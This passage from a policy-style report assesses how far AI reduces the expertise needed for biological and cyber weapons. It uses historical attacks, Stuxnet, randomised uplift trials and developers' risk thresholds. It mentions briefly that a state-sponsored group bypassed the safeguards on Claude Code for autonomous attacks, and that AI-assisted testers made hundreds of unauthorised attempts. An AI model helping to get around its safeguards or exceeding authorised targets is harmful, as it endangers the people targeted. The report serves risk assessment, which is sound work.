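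Several scientists think even the lower figures are too high. The virologist Angela Rasmussen wrote that there are thousands of virologists "but far fewer with these skills", and that nobody could do such work in a garage. Zach Adelman, a biologist at Texas A&M University, told Undark that the warnings sounded like Esvelt's "typical scare tactics". But when asked whether one determined person could secretly make a strain of flu, Adelman answered "Maybe", adding that the experiments take substantial resources even in ideal circumstances. Leitenberg called all of the 2021 testimony "unbelievably exaggerated" and pointed out that making a virus is not the same as carrying out an attack.

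None of these critics offered their own number. Rasmussen made the most useful objection by challenging the assumption most likely to be wrong, that a degree in the field is good evidence of practical ability. Asking a random sample of virologists what they had personally done in the past five years would settle much of the disagreement.

Esvelt expects the number to grow mainly because new techniques spread. He writes that other laboratories typically reproduce an advance from a leading laboratory within a year, undergraduates can do so after about five years, and high-school students after 12 or 13. He argues that scientists now publish instructions detailed enough to make tacit knowledge largely unnecessary. On his timetable, high-school students could have repeated the poliovirus work by about 2015. There is no sign that any have, though a responsible school would not allow it. An average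 for biotechnology as a whole may be a poor guide to work with dangerous viruses, which few beginners get to practise.

Esvelt's claim also depends on someone first identifying a virus likely to start a new pandemic. In 2022 he wrote that nobody had yet identified one, so none of the 30,000 could start a pandemic this way. He told Congress that finding or engineering such a virus would take basic research beyond most malicious groups, and that leading scientists had spent well over $100 million searching without finding a convincing candidate. Montague also expects such work to need a large research programme. They differ over what happens after legitimate scientists publish such a discovery. Esvelt thinks the number of people able to misuse it would then jump from almost none to thousands.

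### Attacks that succeeded and attempts that failed

Very few private groups have tried to make biological weapons. Leitenberg compared five databases covering nearly all of the twentieth century and found only a handful of cases in which anyone outside a government had prepared a pathogen or tried to. One database recorded a single death from biological or chemical terrorism in the United States in 100 years.

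Three of the real cases differ sharply in the training and access of the people involved.

| Case | Who did the technical work | Laboratory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee poisonings, 1984 | A small group led by a nurse | The commune's own medical laboratory | 751 people ill, no deaths |
| Al-Qaeda, about 1999–2001 | A former laboratory technician, with advice from a microbiologist | A site in Afghanistan, probably never in full use | No weapon |
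| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One career researcher, according to the FBI | A US Army biodefence laboratory | 5 deaths, 17 others ill |

The Rajneeshees were followers of an Indian guru who had founded a commune in Oregon. In 1984 some of them spread a common food-poisoning bacterium in a nearby town, hoping to keep opponents away from a local election. They already had a working laboratory and medical staff for whom the task was within ordinary competence. Leitenberg wrote in 2005 that they were the only terrorist group known to have grown a pathogen successfully. The authorities did not establish that the outbreak was deliberate until about a year later, after the guru publicly accused former aides. Without that accusation, the case might be missing from the databases.

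The anthrax letters of 2001 involved far more specialised skill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had spent about two decades at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, had prepared and posted them alone. In 2011, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that it could not, on its own, establish where the anthrax had come from. The FBI had other evidence, but Ivins died in 2008, before it could be tested at trial.

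If the FBI was right about Ivins, the core team was one person, and the anthrax attack is the strongest single piece of evidence that a lone expert can carry out a deadly biological attack. But he had a salary, a well-equipped laboratory, colleagues who knew the subject, and a legitimate reason to work with anthrax. If the FBI was wrong, the number of people involved is unknown, though the need for training is less in doubt. In 2005, before the FBI accused Ivins, Leitenberg described the material as a high-quality preparation and warned that the attack would reveal little about foreign terrorists if it turned out to have links to the American biodefence programme.

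Al-Qaeda was in almost the reverse position: its leaders had a safe haven, but they had put very little money into the work and had no specialist willing to do it. In a memorandum of April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri complained that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Its early efforts, mostly on chemicals, had gone badly, and he concluded that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". People who write about AI advisers worry that AI could fill this same need for a specialist.

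The group did find a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate. He attended scientific conferences in Europe, collected published papers, suggested how to equip a laboratory and estimated how long it would take to train the staff. But Leitenberg found that the microbiologist was not prepared to do any laboratory work. That work went to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had earned a bachelor's degree in biological sciences in California in 1987. Sufaat had then worked as a laboratory technician in the Malaysian military and run a company that tested blood and urine for drugs.

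Al-Qaeda therefore divided the work between someone who had the knowledge and someone who had some laboratory experience, much as a novice with an AI adviser would. This arrangement was never properly tested, because Sufaat had only a few months in 2001, lost several weeks of them to travel, and never obtained suitable material. Malaysian police arrested him that December, and by then American forces had overrun the site in Afghanistan. One adviser and one technician were not enough in that time and place, but we can't tell from this failure how they would have done with two undisturbed years.

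American investigators agree that al-Qaeda had no usable weapon, but disagree about how far its programme had got. The commission on the September 2001 attacks reported that Sufaat spent several months trying to grow a pathogen, whereas Leitenberg doubts that the laboratory was working. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence called the programme extensive, well organised and more advanced than analysts had believed, but admitted doubts about some of its sources. A member of that commission told Leitenberg that these claims deserved as much scepticism as the earlier ones about Iraq's biological weapons, which had proved wrong.

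In the two attacks that succeeded, the people responsible already had the right training and could use an existing laboratory without attracting attention. Al-Qaeda had to acquire expertise and a laboratory in secret, and Aum Shinrikyo put the wrong kind of specialist in charge. There are only a few cases, and the two successful attacks had very different aims. But the cases suggest that access and practical experience have mattered more than the size of the group, and that an insider is more dangerous than an outsider who has read the same books.

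### What the absence of attacks can show

No small group is known to have made and used an engineered pathogen. Leitenberg, who began studying biological weapons in the 1960s, told Undark in 2022 that "the real bioterrorists" had still not made anything. Legitimate researchers did all of the work that shows how few people the science now requires. The attacks that hurt people used organisms found in nature.

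If Esvelt is right about the number of skilled people, this absence is evidence that such people very rarely want to cause mass harm. Suppose that 30,000 people had the skills for ten years and none of them attacked anyone with a virus they had made. Counting one chance per person per year, that is 300,000 chances. By a standard statistical rule, something that has not happened in a given number of independent chances probably has a true rate below three divided by that number. The yearly rate of such attacks would then be below one in 100,000 for each skilled person.

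That limit allows at most about one attack every three years among 30,000 people. If AI gives the same ability to ten million people, the same limit would allow up to 100 attacks a year. The true rate may be far lower, but ten years without an attack among 30,000 people are too few to show it.

If the critics are right that fewer people have had the skills (say, 1,000), there have been only 10,000 chances, and the limit rises to about one in 3,300 a year. Having fewer capable people makes the present safer, but it also means that the lack of attacks is weaker evidence of how a larger number would behave. Scientists with long careers may also behave differently from other people, and some may have held back only because, as Esvelt says, nobody had identified a virus worth making.

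## Cyber weapons, where expertise was the main constraint

A cyber weapon is software that disrupts an opponent's computers or damages the machinery those computers control. Making one takes no fissile material, no living organisms and little manual work, so the supply of experts has mattered more than for other weapons. If AI can replace missing experts, the effect should appear first in cyber weapons.

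Cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Michael Sulmeyer (2026) explains that attackers have struggled to predict results, work within secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. He thinks the shortage of experts has mattered most, and that AI will ease it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a similar reason for the modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's invasion of Ukraine: a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. At roughly 2,000 hours per full-time year, that may be only a few person-years, compared with about 1,700 person-years for South Africa's nuclear weapons staff.

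### The people behind Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is probably the most closely studied cyber weapon. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and analysts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel.

Symantec, an American security company, analyzed the Stuxnet program for months. Its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) estimated that the core team was five to ten people working for six months. That comes to 2.5 to 5 person-years, about as much as the Livermore physicists put into their paper design. The estimate leaves out most of the supporting workforce, including managers, quality testers and the people who set up copies of the target's equipment. Bruce Schneier's *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus* (2010) reported similar estimates of eight to ten people for six months.

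Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, used a different method and estimated a minimum of six people. Two parts of the code differed so much in structure that he thought separate groups had written them. He believed each person had years of experience in engineering or materials science, and that "hacking skills wouldn't have helped them a bit". If his six wrote only the part that did the sabotage, the whole core team was probably near or above the top of Symantec's range.

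All these figures are guesses based on the finished program, because neither government has published a staff list. The six-month estimate is the least reliable. Symantec later found a version in operation between 2007 and 2009, with signs of activity as early as 2005. If five to ten people worked on the program throughout the five years before its discovery, the total would be 25 to 50 person-years, ten times the original estimate.

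The attackers also needed much more than programmers. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) compared the operation's costs and benefits for both sides. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, concludes that intelligence was the main expense. To sabotage the centrifuges secretly, the attackers had to know in detail how Iranian engineers ran them. Much of that knowledge is tacit, so collecting it takes human spies.

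Getting access to the plant was a separate problem. According to Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014), all the infections began outside the plant, with five initial victims, so the attackers had to know a good deal about other organisations as well as Natanz.

Symantec's difficulties suggest how specialised the work was. After months of analysis, its researchers understood the code but could not tell whether it controlled a pump, a conveyor belt or a centrifuge. They publicly asked for help from anyone who had programmed large control systems in several industries.

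By Slayton's estimate, the operation set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and skilled labour was the largest cost on both sides. Expertise was therefore the main constraint, but the expertise required included nuclear engineering and espionage as well as programming.

### From advisers to agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people on a series of security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use leading AI models.

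The models made little measurable difference. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but most of the estimated effects could have been due to chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Safeguards may have reduced the effect, since the models refused requests from half of the people who had access to them.

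The result was soon out of date. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves instead of only advising a person (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The instructions contained no real security knowledge, but the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been allowed eight hours.

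Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install the software could now do the same. This is an inference, since no novices took part in the second test, but it is reasonable because the researchers did little beyond restarting stalled processes. The models were newer and were also acting instead of advising, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

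*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures for how many people AI might replace in professional-style penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The study matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by their experience of this work, and gave one member of each pair an AI agent. In eight hours, participants with AI made 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without, so by number of findings one tester with AI did the work of nearly three. Thirteen of the 20 participants with AI made findings on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without.

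The gain is smaller for the groups as a whole. Together, the 20 people with AI made 104 different findings and the 20 without made 62, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.7. People who used the same model tended to follow the same paths, and they missed 11 serious weaknesses that the unaided group found. Someone working without AI also got the highest individual score. Ten copies of one AI system are therefore unlikely to be as useful as ten experts who think differently, even if each copy is as good as an expert.

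The human testers still contributed something. The same agent working alone made 22 findings, more than the average person in either group, but never got into the internal network.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for cyber work, and limited access to selected companies so they could secure their software first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy institute IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk.

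AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview also took over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, without human help. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to do the same. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

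In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting known flaws, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use, so people were probably also searching much harder. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it.

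Companies that used the model were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, which would make them at least 17 times as fast. The saving in staff is probably smaller, because people still have to check the findings and fix the flaws.

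Such figures go out of date quickly because progress has been so fast. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. The newer rate means a nearly sixfold increase each year, compared with less than threefold at the older rate.

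In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the model failed on a simulated industrial site, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and not in the industrial equipment. Epoch AI reports that a later version completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. But a simulation probably contains little of the unwritten knowledge that Stuxnet's makers had to get from spies. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, concludes that AI reduces the expertise attackers need, but that attacks on industrial systems still depend on knowledge of the process and the particular site.

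### What attackers have done with AI

According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026), Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes the group's campaign as apparently the first publicly known case of AI by itself conducting multi-step attacks on well-defended real targets, although the damage is unknown. Quartz reports that the hackers still had to approve the agent's actions.

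A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled staff already, so AI seems to have sped up experts' work rather than let novices do without experts. Nobody outside the group knows how many people it employed before and after it began using AI, so outsiders can't calculate how much labor AI saved.

Ordinary criminals seem to have gained much less. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Skilled criminals used AI for routine programming, while beginners got more use from ready-made tools than from AI. Beginners could already buy these tools from other criminals as a service, with customer support, so they had less need of AI to make up for their lack of expertise.

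Money and trust can also matter more than skill. Experts who contributed to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) said that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' data and demands payment, is getting the gang to accept you, rather than anything technical. They said one gang had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

The forum evidence runs only to the end of 2025, before the agents that solved RAND's challenges. It shows that criminals were slow to benefit from AI advice, but it is weak evidence about agents that do the work for them.

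### Defenders with the same models

A system's owners can use AI to find its flaws before an attacker does. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that teams in a British government exercise made 407 security findings in the government's own public code. Some of the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a system or expose its data.

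Whether attack or defence gains more from AI is disputed. Maschmeyer (2026) expects defence to benefit more because AI is good at detection and bad at deception. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* adds that attackers who automate their work may move faster but run a higher risk of getting caught. The penetration-testing study gives this some support, as participants with AI made 505 attempts on systems they had no permission to test, compared with 8 by those without. That many stray attempts would make a secret operation easier to notice.

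CNAS gives a reason to expect the opposite. The best AI is expensive to run, and an attacker can spend on a single target the money that a defender has to spread across every system.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until the system's owner repairs it. Epoch AI thinks that if models like Mythos Preview became widely available, defenders would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Some sceptics point out that the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as an early version of Mythos Preview, led to no catastrophe. That is mildly encouraging, but some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because intruders who want to steal information have good reason to stay hidden.

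### Comparing digital and physical weapons

The sudden success on RAND's challenges is a poor guide to how much AI would help with physical weapons. Part of that success may have come from letting AI do the work, and AI can do much less of the work in a wet lab or an enrichment plant. An agent working on software also finds out quickly whether an attempt has succeeded. It can fail many times in an hour while losing little, whereas a failed experiment can use up weeks and materials without revealing what went wrong. A model's effect on the expertise needed for cyber weapons is therefore probably close to an upper limit on its effect for physical weapons as a whole.

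The cyber evidence applies more directly to work people do on a computer, such as much of the Livermore physicists' design, but not to producing fissile material.

Even if programming had been easier, the Stuxnet attackers would still have needed spies, test equipment and a way into the plant. Karnofsky likewise warns that a damaging attack requires far more than a flaw and a means of exploiting it. Physical weapons have more requirements of this kind, so making expertise easier to get should increase the number of groups capable of building them by less than it would for cyber weapons.

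RAND's first trial ended in January 2026, and by April its main result no longer described what the available systems could do. A biology trial's finding of little uplift could go out of date just as quickly if participants failed because they lacked knowledge, but it should last longer if they lacked manual skill.

Cyber weapons also differ in how much harm they could do. Stuxnet killed nobody, as Andrew Futter, a scholar of nuclear strategy, points out. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. But Karnofsky thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some other AI risks, and he puts the possible cost of a biological or chemical catastrophe in the trillions of dollars.

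Restricting access to a new model also protects better against cyberattacks than against biological ones. A software company can use a few months' head start to find flaws and send fixes to millions of computers, but few countries could develop a vaccine and give it to their whole population in that time.

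## What trials of AI assistance have measured

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit research group in Massachusetts, gave 153 novices access to a wet lab for eight weeks. Those who could use AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than those who had only the internet, although they tended to get further before they stopped. The AI models in the trial are now far behind the best available, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026.

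### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biology or a related field. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could search the web, read textbooks and watch videos, but the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar in talent and motivation, so AI would be the most likely cause of any large difference in their results.

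The participants attempted five harmless tasks that stood in for the skills needed to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core of the trial. Participants worked alone, and the organisers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who marked the results did not know which group a sample came from.

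Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The clearest difference was in a core task that requires careful handling and judging results by eye. In the AI group, 69% completed it, compared with 55% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a difference less likely to be due to chance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues made many such comparisons, so one or two are likely to look impressive by chance.

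The organisers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the other group. This pattern is better evidence that AI helped than the result on any single task, but the 21 results are not independent, because someone who completes an early step is more likely to reach the later ones.

### What the results allow

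So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison shows very little. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group's success rate would have been 9.1%, compared with 6.6% for the group without AI. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling of the odds of success almost two times in three, and a tripling about one time in four.

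Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 85% chance that AI helped at all.

If one novice in five can complete a task without AI, the trial's central estimate implies that 28% could complete it with AI. The interval runs from 15% to 52%, so the trial is compatible both with AI slightly lowering a novice's chances, perhaps by giving confident but wrong advice, and with AI more than doubling them. A fivefold gain is hard to reconcile with this result, at least for the models of mid-2025.

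The trial also leaves out much of what a real project would involve. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one piece of work, which made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret. But participants could not study at home, and their sessions came to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, which made success harder than it would be for a determined person who could spend far longer.

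### Experts expected more

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most of the 77 expected the novices to do better than they did.

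| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The figures are the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate, even for people who had no AI. Like the veterans Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, they may have forgotten how much they know. Their error is also a reason to be careful with any estimate of novices' abilities based on an expert's impression, including the estimate by WHO's advisers that undergraduates could recreate smallpox. There were only 17 virologists, however, so their exact median is unreliable.

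The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. When then asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. They evidently thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would raise the overall risk by much less than five times, presumably because an outbreak depends on many other things.

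The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since Parry and colleagues note that AI models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

### Did people lack knowledge or skill?

People may have failed because they lacked knowledge, which better models could supply, or because they lacked manual skill. The trial contains evidence for both.

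More than half of the novices in the internet group succeeded, without a mentor, at one task that the organisers had expected to be hard. People normally learn it from a mentor, and it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. This result is evidence against the idea that a beginner can hardly ever acquire such skills alone, though more than nine in ten of the same group failed to complete the full set of tasks in the time they had.

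Another core task required more planning and analysis on a computer, and the models often gave participants wrong details for it. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. The models' errors were failures of knowledge, and 2026 models would probably make fewer of them.

The way people used the models partly supports the opposite conclusion. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, but those who uploaded more photographs or used AI more heavily did no better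 on the only task at which enough people succeeded to allow a comparison.

On balance, the trial probably understates what novices could do with today's models, but we don't know by how much. Karnofsky has proposed including a group that can consult a human expert online. That would have helped to show whether the novices were limited by the models of 2025 or by how much any advice can help a beginner.

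### Why test scores look more alarming

AI models look much more capable on written tests than the Active Site trial suggests. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3.

Novices also do far better with AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison.

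The models were from about the same generation as those in the wet-lab trial, yet the bottom of this interval is just above the top of that trial's interval. This study measured the accuracy of answers and the wet-lab trial measured success in the laboratory, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It fits the expectation that AI helps most on tasks it can do itself.

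The comparison with experts is weaker than it sounds. On most question sets, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask the colleagues they would consult in a real laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written questions, so that part of the result depends on a very small group.

A model's high test score can fail to carry over to the laboratory for several reasons. Experts write the test questions in technical language and pick out the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice what matters and describe it, often without the right words. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often did better than novices using it, so novices often don't get the full benefit of a model's ability, even on tasks that involve no physical work. In the laboratory, they must also carry out the advice correctly.

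Errors also accumulate over a long task, such as Levi's 20 steps to a nuclear attack. Someone with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 steps, and no second chances, has only about a 12% chance of completing them all, even though 90% would be an outstanding score on most tests. Real novices can retry, as they could in the Active Site trial, but each attempt takes time, and they first have to work out which step went wrong.

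A model that cannot answer an expert's questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, so for years a low test score was a good reason not to worry. The best models now beat experts on most such tests, and METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that companies can therefore no longer rule out danger this way. A high score does not establish that the danger is real, because that requires trials with people.

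### Models since the trial

By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58% on an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The average expert scores 22%. Two slightly older Anthropic models scored 55% and 59%, so the test no longer separates new models very well. On three of four knowledge tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had tested before (SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*).

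Models have also moved from answering questions to doing long tasks. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step biology tasks that require some programming, the leading models match or exceed human experts. In the same study, a small OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot, which completed a routine task. If such robots become common, they could take over some of the handling that limited the novices, though someone would still have to buy, load and maintain them.

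None of this shows how well a novice with a 2026 model would do in the laboratory. RAND's first cyber result was out of date within months. Results in biology may stay current for longer, but results from models more than a year old are a poor basis for reassurance.

The trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four major new models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR's account by one of the people behind the trial. The trial took four people more than a year, whereas a company usually releases a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing its training. Finding people able to run the trial was a bigger obstacle than its $1.9 million cost. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. That would work for a model that its developer can still restrict, but not for one whose weights are already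 public.

At least one developer has begun similar work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes early wet-lab trials for more capable models. Reflection tested Beam itself only with a small written exercise in which novices planned a hypothetical attack. Beam helped them less than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. This comparison helps show whether another release adds to the danger, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI. If every developer compares its new model only with the best one already available, each release can look harmless while the total help from AI keeps growing.

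### What the developers have concluded

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed this threshold, but says it is hard to be fully confident either way.

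The higher threshold, which covers new types of weapon, bears closely on how many experts AI could replace. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short because it produces few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and states its own figures with too much confidence. It also makes mistakes that only an expert would catch.

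The margin seems to be shrinking. In June 2026, Anthropic called its finding on an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards, even though the model did not cross the higher threshold. When Anthropic released its newest models in November, it put strong biology safeguards on the one open to everyone and offered the other only to organisations that apply for access (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

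OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly treats all three models in that family as "High" in biological and chemical risk, a level OpenAI defines as giving meaningful help to a novice. OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialised biology model, also reached that level but not the next one, "Critical". Google says it applies safeguards before a model reaches one of the company's thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added an earlier warning level for some kinds of risk.

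These classifications are decisions about safeguards, not measurements of uplift. When OpenAI applied the High level to its ChatGPT agent, it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. Acting before the evidence is complete is sensible when a mistake could do so much harm. But readers cannot infer from a High rating that novices have succeeded at anything, or from the Active Site trial that current models are safe.

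### Who took part

Most trials so far have tested novices, usually one at a time. The first three rows of the table cover older studies and follow the summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

| Trial | Participants | Kind of work | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 small teams | Written plans | None that chance could not explain |
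| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers | Mild at most, and possibly chance |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per group | Written plans | 1.7 times with one model, 2.5 times with another |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer tasks | 4.2 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Wet lab | About 1.4 times, uncertain |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 people with little or no training | Written plans | Clear for one of four kinds of weapon |

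The RAND and OpenAI studies are now mainly of historical interest. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested GPT-4. Even the models in the Active Site trial were far more capable than those.

The largest trial is by Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. It is part of a framework, published in July 2026, for deciding when a model's help is large enough to matter. Some participants wrote a plan with only a search engine, some used AI, and others wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI the next day. Experts who did not know which plans involved AI then scored them. Under the framework, an improvement counts as "material" only if it is unlikely to be due to chance, is at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appears in both new and revised plans.

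The gain met that standard only for radiological weapons, which spread radiation without a nuclear explosion. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer met the standard on a second test. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons the gain fell short, even though the experts rated the AI's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the weapon. Expert-level instruction did not guarantee a much better plan. But the participants had only about a day. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. Such guesses can be far off, as the virologists' forecasts for the Active Site trial were.

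The framework excludes both untrained and skilled people. For chemical and biological weapons, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. Gupta and colleagues exclude untrained people because the untrained could not act on the advice. They exclude skilled people because they could plan an attack without AI, and because companies' safety rules mostly concern people whom a model newly enables.

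Leaving completely unskilled people out of trials is reasonable, but the case for leaving out skilled people is much weaker. Gupta and colleagues worry that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect, but in a randomised trial the experts without AI would have the same ability, so it would not add to the difference between the groups. A person with a doctorate in one field also cannot necessarily do the work of a whole team. Estimates of the smallest team that could build a nuclear weapon, Aum Shinrikyo's choice of the wrong specialist and al-Qaeda's search for the right one all suggest that the usual problem is a missing speciality. An AI system that fills such a gap would make success possible for a group of skilled people who could not have succeeded before.

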